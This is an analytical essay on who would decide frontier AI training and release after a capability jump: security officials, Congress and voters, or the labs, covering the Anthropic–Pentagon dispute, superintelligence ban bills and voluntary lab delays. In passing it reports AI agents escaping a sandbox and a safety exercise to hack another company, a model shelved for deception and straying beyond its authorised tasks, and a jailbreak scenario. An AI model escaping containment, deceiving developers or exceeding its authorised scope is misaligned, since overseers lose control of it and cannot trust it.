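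Other forecasts vary widely. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a 13% estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus for a government project building "transformative AI", and a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the government has a say over the leading lab's training and release decisions by 2027. The economist Sebastien Laye claimed in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the workshop had ruled out a second Manhattan Project, although the workshop had put the chance at one in three.

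### A staged path to state control

In June 2026 The Cairo Review described a series of stages in which government ownership comes last, if at all. The last column of the table below matches each stage to events in the United States.

| Stage | What the government gains | Signs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports, disclosure of large computing clusters | Voluntary testing |
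| Conditional permission | A say over risky releases and over who may use a model | The Fable 5 restriction; limits on GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Classified development, priority access to chips and power, labs that depend on defence contracts | Claude in classified systems; Anthropic engineers at the NSA |
| Ownership | The lab itself | None, though Trump has shown interest in equity stakes |

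The United States has not gone through these stages in order. Claude was in classified systems before the government had any settled way to test new models, so the stages are better understood as kinds of control than as steps. Ownership also doesn't necessarily bring control. The government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and a minority shareholder in an AI lab might collect dividends without having a say in its decisions. Mike Masnick complains in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) that Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists now welcome such stakes.

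Four triggers could push Washington towards the later stages:

- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning;
- regulators learn of a major training run, jump or release too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models for targeting, logistics or cyber operations;
- a rival gains ground, for example through a Chinese breakthrough.

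The second trigger complicates the link between visibility and authority, because secrecy protects a lab's independence only until officials find out, and their surprise then becomes an argument for tighter control. The third trigger doesn't require a jump, because dependence grows with each contract.

### The dispute over military use

In autumn 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since that September) asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might treat it as essential to the country and use the Defense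 Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Days later, the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied that designation to an American company.

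The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used Claude. Once a model runs on a classified system, the customer gains much of the practical authority that Anthropic had over Fable 5. The company's main leverage is its freedom to refuse the next contract, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. If labs compete for government work, officials can get the terms they want without seizing a company.

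The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. In August the federal trial court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. A Pentagon official then said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

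This is good evidence that security officials can punish a lab quickly and keep up the pressure while the courts decide, but weaker evidence that they can take one over. Anthropic kept its two limits and went on training models and selling them to other customers. The dispute concerned only one of the five decisions, restricting use, and it began with a contract, not a capability jump. After a jump, the government would have wanted the model more and the company could have asked for more. Even after the ban, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

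### Why China may not need to seize its labs

The Cairo Review also lists state investment in computing centres, government purchasing and technical standards among the tools Beijing uses to steer AI firms. Beijing has reasons to keep those firms private. It wants AI to spread through the economy, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies. There is no evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved with the military as Anthropic and OpenAI are with American agencies.

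Beijing might go further if a vital lab resisted guidance, if labs moved their computing beyond its reach, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if war threatened over Taiwan. Perhaps the most important case is evidence that an American lab had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on firms whose interests differed from the state's. A jump in capability in the United States could therefore change who controls AI in China. Even then, the first steps would probably be tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions, while the company continued to operate under its own name.

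### Objections and replies

Seizing a lab would be expensive and legally risky. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) suggests that the state take the labs for "$20 and bus fare", but courts are unlikely to agree. The usual reply is that officials don't need to own the labs. Defence manufacturers are private companies, but they have security clearances, government customers and a duty to put military orders first in a crisis. This answers the objection about compensation, but constitutional limits would still apply, since the California court found that the government had violated two amendments without taking any property.

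Researchers might also leave if officials took charge. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, against the Department of War, so resistance to state pressure extends beyond one company. The workshop participants ranked consortia and contracts above nationalization partly because these arrangements let the government draw on private talent. They would keep engineers who dislike bureaucracy but do little to keep those who object to the military purpose.

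If Washington can cut off an American model without explanation, foreign customers have more reason to switch to open Chinese models, which anyone can download and run. Security officials would probably accept some lost sales to contain a dangerous ability. A harder problem for them is that the best open models are only months behind the leading American ones, so restricting a lab may only delay the ability's spread.

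The last objection is that one executive would hold too much power. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues generally against central control. In a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Aschenbrenner argues that the alternative is worse, because courts, elections and military law have restrained American governments for centuries and nothing similar restrains a chief executive with a superintelligent system. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses.

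Aschenbrenner's reply depends on how well those restraints work. The appeals court had earlier declined to suspend the ban, citing the risk of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict". A jump that frightened officials would probably make judges even more cautious. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it does, its decision will help settle how far a defence secretary can go against a lab without asking Congress.

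## The view that voters and legislatures would take charge

The powers that officials used against Anthropic came from laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Congress could replace them with a law written for AI, and state legislatures could pass their own. People who hold the second forecast think a visible jump would push Congress and the states to act.

People who hold this view argue that Americans already distrust AI companies but rarely vote on the issue because they pay little attention to it. They expect a visible jump in AI capability to get voters' attention, and elected politicians to then compete to act. Their conclusion depends on every one of these claims.

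### From distrust to legislation

Public distrust of AI companies is the easiest part of this view to establish. Chris McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes AI as already deeply unpopular, and a 2025 Gallup poll found that 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development. But distrust of the companies doesn't imply trust in Congress, which usually ranks below large technology companies in Gallup's surveys of confidence in institutions, and voters who distrust both may not care which one decides.

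The claim about attention is also plausible. McGuire calls AI a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election, and it was not on Gallup's list of voters' most important issues when he wrote, but he expects it to be the top issue in 2028. Gardels makes a similar prediction in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*. If most voters already want rules, politicians would not have to persuade them once those voters started paying attention.

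A bill can fail in Congress even when it has public support and attention. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers. A Senate proposal to expand the checks got 54 votes in April 2013 but needed 60. An AI bill would probably face the same threshold, and perhaps a presidential veto.

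It is harder to test whether a jump would supply the attention. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A day later Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, posted "Ban RSI", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The timing suggests a link, but Casar had already introduced a much broader ban in September, so his post is weak evidence that a jump would move voters.

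The evidence that politicians compete is better. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes possible 2028 presidential candidates rushing out AI proposals in September. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law calling for independent oversight of AI companies. A week later Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill with a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

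These politicians were responding to an accident and a series of public warnings, so their rush shows how politicians react when AI is in the news for any reason. Newsom could act at once because California's legislature had already passed a law. The others could only make proposals, and candidates can get credit for proposals even if they never pass.

### Whether a disaster has to come first

In his August essay *Warning Shots: A Theory*, David Krueger argues that governments could act on AI before anyone dies. Many people who expect legislatures to act think only a catastrophe would make them do it. Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public, according to Morning Answer Chicago's *David Krueger on AI*. In a March opinion article, Krueger (2026) urged people to demand protection from AI companies and from their government.

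His argument is about the reference class, the past cases a forecaster uses to judge a new one. People who expect a disaster first are thinking of events like Chernobyl or 9/11. Politicians could wait in those cases because the danger was mostly to other people. A senator who ignores the safety of oil tankers or airliners is unlikely to die as a result. An AI that escaped human control could kill everyone, including the senator, and might do so without a smaller disaster first. Krueger concludes that leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power.

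He thinks nuclear weapons are the better comparison. Governments recognised their destructive potential before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, although they disagreed about the details.

Krueger is right that personal danger gives politicians a motive that an oil spill does not. But the nuclear comparison only partly supports the idea that legislatures would take charge. American leaders responded to the bomb's potential by building one in secret, and most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. In 1946 Congress did settle who would control atomic energy, but the result was the policy monopoly that Baumgartner and Jones described. The United States and the Soviet Union also could not agree on details such as inspections and when the United States would give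 up its bombs, so both kept building them.

Leaders would also have to believe in the particular danger Krueger describes. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A president who thinks AI will determine which country dominates the world, but doesn't think it could escape control, has a reason to speed up.

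One reader replied to Krueger that most people's beliefs on such matters are emotional and change after something visceral happens, seldom after an abstract prediction. Nuclear history supports this reply better for the public than for leaders. Roosevelt acted, though slowly, on a written warning. But the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, after fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war.

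The same reader thought that fiction could be vivid enough, and there is some precedent. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles, although he had many other reasons to do so. If vividness matters this much, a jump that people can watch, such as a model taking over a computer network on video, would influence voters and legislators far more than a record benchmark score.

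Krueger also thinks public statements can draw attention without a disaster. His example is Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to it. So legislators do respond to argument, but this bill would track self-improving AI and leave the companies to decide what to build.

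The evidence since July is mixed. After more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* complained that society was "still mostly not waking up" but hoped the accident might still change that.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards,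 and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a system that only equaled human performance would also have been illegal.

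The ban also covers six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, including a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use inside a company.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI probably passed that figure with GPT-4 in 2023, so the pause would cover any serious successor to today's leading models. It would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means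 dissolution.

The table applies the bill to the five decisions that companies mostly make today.

| Decision | Who would hold it under the bill |
|---|---|
| Train | Congress for superintelligence, which it would ban; the department for other advanced models, by reviewing plans |
| Test | The department, which would monitor models at every stage |
| Release | The department, which would have to approve public deployment |
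| Restrict use | The department, probably through its rules and charters |
| Halt | Congress, through the initial pause; afterwards the department, which could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities |

Congress would settle two large questions itself and leave almost everything else to an executive department, whose head the president would nominate. The president would also have considerable control over the pause, and could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it sooner by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. So even if Congress prevailed, the president could end up making most of the later decisions.

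Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but if the press release is accurate, the labs' leading models would be illegal as soon as the bill passed. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

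The bill also faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, called for a more measured approach.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. This new bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions once without defining. The definition would have to distinguish a model that designs its successor from a coding assistant that helps an engineer design one.

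In Britain, members of Parliament have also tried to ban superintelligent AI, and the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking chips. Governments would negotiate such an agreement, so American voters could influence it only through the leaders they elect, and Chinese citizens would have almost no say.

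### Direct votes and citizens' assemblies

Sanders said in his announcement that the American people and people throughout the world must determine the future of humanity. Like nearly every proposal for a ban or a pause, his bill relies on representatives rather than a public vote. Letting the public decide directly would require different procedures.

The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states let citizens put proposed laws on the ballot. In 2018 a California property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered enough signatures for a vote on data privacy. Legislators passed a privacy law within about a week so that he would withdraw the measure, and voters strengthened the law two years later. A ballot measure on AI could put similar pressure on legislators in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

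Companies can use ballot measures too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a successful California measure that let them avoid treating their drivers as employees. Congress could also override a state vote on AI. Ballot measures take months to organise and offer only a yes or a no, so they are much better suited to broad questions, such as whether anyone should build superintelligence, than to whether a lab should release a particular model next week.

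A citizens' assembly can handle more complicated questions. Organisers choose members by lottery, like a jury, and the members hear from experts, discuss the issue over several weekends and make recommendations. In 2024 Belgium held a 60-member assembly on AI to advise European leaders. But an assembly usually has no power to decide. In 2017 Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, but the change took effect only after a referendum and a vote in parliament. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened several of them.

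Most Americans would have their largest say over AI in the 2028 presidential election. The election could shift authority away from the companies without giving much of it to Congress, because a president elected to control AI might prefer to use executive orders and export controls rather than wait for 60 senators to support a bill.

### Staying power, party lines and side issues

Companies employ lobbyists who work on AI every day, while most voters think about it only occasionally. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 American policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on the outcome after accounting for what wealthy people and organised interest groups wanted. On this view, companies only need to wait for public attention to fade.

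One reply is that most of those 1,779 questions never became prominent, and lobbying works best when few voters are paying attention. The AI industry is also divided. Some of its leaders want more government oversight than Trump does, and some of its employees want a ban. But executives who ask for rules may expect to help write them. Voters would have their best chance of taking charge if they won a permanent regulator before public attention faded. Downs argued that such agencies usually outlast the public alarm that led to them.

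The issue could also split along party lines. Sanders and Casar are both progressives, and Trump has attacked what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If Republican voters came to see AI regulation as a left-wing cause, a jump could increase support for it among Democrats and opposition among Republicans. Climate policy split the parties in a similar way. In 2008 both presidential candidates supported a system of tradeable permits to limit carbon emissions, and two years later a bill to create one died in the Senate.

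The partisan split is incomplete so far. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, have found common ground in opposing data centres. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, is co-leading the bill to monitor self-improving AI. But it is easier for the two parties to oppose data centres together than to agree on who should approve an AI model, and a jump in capability would force them to take positions on approval.

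People might also direct their outrage at the wrong problem. The If Anyone Builds It page *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies a book on the danger of superintelligence, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. The labs could respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that the government must let them hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. The disaster would then leave the companies with more freedom. Gardels describes another diversion, in which both parties come to support giving the public a share of AI wealth. That could make voters richer without giving them any say over what the labs build.

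Campaigners can sometimes use a side issue to build support for limits on AI. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (US Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Labs need computing power to train models, so people who object to a data centre because of their electricity bills would also be supporting a limit on training. But labs could still train in the data centres they already have or build new ones abroad, and a company that offered to pay its neighbours' electricity bills might win over much of the opposition.

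## The view that AI companies would go on deciding

If neither officials nor legislators take over decisions about AI, the companies will keep making them. People who expect this outcome give three separate arguments. A shock may produce no useful response, it may persuade people that the companies should build faster, or the companies may limit themselves convincingly enough that governments leave the decisions to them.

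### Why a shock might be wasted

Many people in AI policy back proposals that could not pass today and expect a dramatic event to change that. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht warns that neither safety campaigners nor supporters of open models can rely on such an event. He defines a wake-up call as an AI-driven event that makes the public care about the issue in the way a particular group wants.

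One problem is that near misses rarely make the news. Leicht's examples include a test that catches an unreliable model before release and an AI agent that orders pathogens from sellers who become suspicious at the last moment. This matters if AI progress makes disasters more likely without producing a series of gradually larger ones. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% in one month, then 2%, 4% and 8% in the next three. The monthly risk has risen eightfold, but there is still about an 86% chance that no disaster happens in those four months.

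Good safeguards could make this worse. If they stop amateurs from misusing a model, the first people to get past them may be well-organised groups capable of doing great damage, with no smaller disaster beforehand to learn from.

Some near misses do change policy. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear explosion but still helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty. The accident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face did limited harm, but it helped prompt possible presidential candidates to propose rules quickly. The public knew what had happened in both cases, whereas most of Leicht's examples would happen out of public view.

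People may also fail to connect a harm with AI. Leicht points out that a cyberattack planned with AI would look much like any other. Investigators might discover AI's role only months later, after governments had tightened network security in response and politicians had moved on. A pandemic would raise the same problem, because pathogens spread much faster than information about their origin. Serious discussion of whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory began only years after the outbreak. This objection applies much more to disasters than to jumps in capability, because AI's involvement is obvious when a lab announces a model far ahead of the trend.

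The event that does get attention may concern the wrong issue. Labs try hardest to prevent the worst harms, so Leicht thinks the first harm they fail to prevent could be more ordinary. A fake video of a senior official might cause a stock market panic, and legislators might respond with rules for social media platforms. If AI caused a wave of job losses, governments would call in unions and employers. Neither response would change who decides whether to train the next model. Chance also matters, since a slow news week can make a minor event look important. Leicht considers the reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 an example of this.

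Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because a politician who has never thought about AI has to ask staff what position to take. By the next shock, the politician has a position to defend and there may already be a law. Leicht compares this with the Maginot Line. France had noticed the German threat but prepared for the wrong attack, and in 1940 German forces went around its fortifications.

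American nuclear policy suggests that early positions can change, but slowly. Its first burst of attention produced a policy monopoly, which critics took about two decades to break up. If AI policy moved at the same speed, the companies would make most of the important decisions in the meantime. The first shock may also have happened already. American politicians spent the autumn of 2026 taking positions on superintelligence, so many people will already have chosen a side when the next jump comes.

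Leicht recommends preparing for shocks by finding better ways to identify AI's part in a harm, and by building alliances with groups such as unions that a shock might suddenly make influential. His argument implies that companies will keep control if their critics are unprepared, not that they will keep it whatever happens.

Relying on warning shots can also be circular. If a warning shot is defined as an event that convinces people of the danger, then saying that one will convince people is true by definition and predicts nothing. The same near miss can convince one person that disaster was close and another that the safeguards worked. Defining a warning shot as an event that reveals a danger avoids part of the problem, because an incident can reveal a danger to specialists while everyone else ignores it. But a forecaster still has to say in advance who would be persuaded, and of what.

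### Why a disaster might lead to faster development

Governments could also respond to an AI disaster by giving the companies more freedom. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this is more likely because a disaster that left people able to respond would almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. In their view, a superintelligent AI that turned against people would not make a clumsy mistake that gave them time to shut it down.

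If an AI system contributes to harm, its makers could blame its lack of capability. In one scenario on the If Anyone Builds It page, a terrorist jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) and uses its help in an attack. The labs reply that the trick worked only because the model was too dumb to detect it, so the solution is a smarter model. This could be partly true, since a more capable model might detect more tricks, but it would also leave the companies in charge of the remedy.

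Outsiders would find it hard to disprove such an explanation. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI labs cannot investigate a failure this way, because nobody understands a model's inner workings well enough. Labs instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Without an agreed cause, each side can offer its own explanation, and the company has most of the evidence.

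Covid-19 is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a shock from which governments learned little. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Researchers still disagree about where the virus came from. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, which few scientists conduct. In August 2025 the research was continuing largely without restriction, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the issue is now harder to deal with because it has become more politicised.

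Yudkowsky and Soares also offer an example that points the other way. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted a ban. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, which favour people who already have a proposal. By December 2026 opponents of superintelligence had a bill in Congress, so they were better prepared than when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote.

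A harmless capability jump may encourage faster development more than a disaster would. If a Chinese lab suddenly took a large lead, many American officials would want their own labs to catch up. If an American lab did, other governments might offer money and electricity to attract it. In both cases the companies would get more support while still deciding what to build.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI have limited themselves

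On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

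Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on future ones. The company is moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders of its capabilities work, to alignment, security and safeguards.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose nearly all of it after two such delays. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both assessments could be right because six weeks is a long time for one company in a close race, but its rivals keep working and its own smaller experiments continue in the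 meantime.

OpenAI has also held back. In September one of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated, and the company paused work on its strongest models in response. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and relayed a Wall Street Journal report that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

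On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all labs agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented the limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

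They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the words that came next. Better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks.

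Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but until society has a way to do so, the labs will decide. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

The table compares who controls each step.

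| Step | Who can change or end it | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic, which will extend it if unsatisfied in January | Criticise it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, which calls it an experiment | Criticise it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, which set the standard and judged the results | Criticise it |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | The labs that agree to them | Nothing specific yet |
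| Outside assessors | The company and the assessors, by agreement | Publish findings, subject to redactions |

Government officials are missing from the table because no law gives them a role in these steps. They could still stop a lab from going ahead, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Forcing a cautious lab to go ahead would be harder, and would probably require the largely untested powers of the Defense Production Act. The companies therefore have more authority to hold back than to release something that frightens officials.

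### What outside assessors can do

In September Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators about the same access to their systems as employees have. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with such embedded evaluators. The first were six METR staff members. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its October announcement.

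In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These assessors can contradict a company in public but cannot stop it from training or releasing a model. They are also limited in what they can tell the public. When METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the company being assessed still decided what the public could see.

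Assessors could still weaken the companies' control indirectly. A lab that makes a sudden advance in private faces no outside pressure over it, but an assessor can make the advance public. An independent account of an accident would also make it harder for a lab to insist on its own explanation. The companies have kept the formal authority but given up some of their advantage in knowledge, which might help officials and legislators later.

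### Why the companies ask for laws

The White House has so far supported self-regulation. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president told reporters that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

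The accord is good evidence for the forecast that the companies would go on deciding, because the government responded to a run of alarming safety failures by asking the companies to supervise themselves more carefully. But the accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The main reply to this forecast is that the companies now want the state to be involved. Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and rules on the overall pace of development. Risk assessments alone would leave the companies to judge their own models. The speed limit would do much more, because it would take away some of their control over training.

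He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes using compliance as a defence against lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate. The bipartisan draft in Congress would instead temporarily override certain state laws.

OpenAI's leaders have made similar requests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that labs could not responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for long, because none could yet align and monitor its models reliably enough. He thinks labs' voluntary promises should become binding standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. Altman told the UN Security Council the same month that countries should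 adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

The companies have a practical reason to ask for government limits. A lab that slows down cannot make its rivals do the same. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Competitors that agree to produce less may also break American antitrust law, so a joint slowdown might need the government's approval. This is the weakest point in the argument that self-restraint would keep the companies in charge. Restraint hurts careful firms most when a rival jumps ahead, and that is when they would have the strongest reason to want the state to limit everyone.

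Critics doubt that asking for laws amounts to giving up control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law that limits speed tends to preserve the leader's advantage, while one that caps capability lets the other firms catch up. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", so the law he wants would regulate the labs' work without stopping it.

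AI companies can ask for a law, but governments still have to pass it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If Amodei is right about their speed, the companies could go on deciding for years after asking governments to take over some of the decisions.

### How voluntary limits become law

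Starting in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google voluntarily published frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do about it. A California law passed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The state can now fine a company that ignores its own framework, but the company still decides what the framework says, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous.

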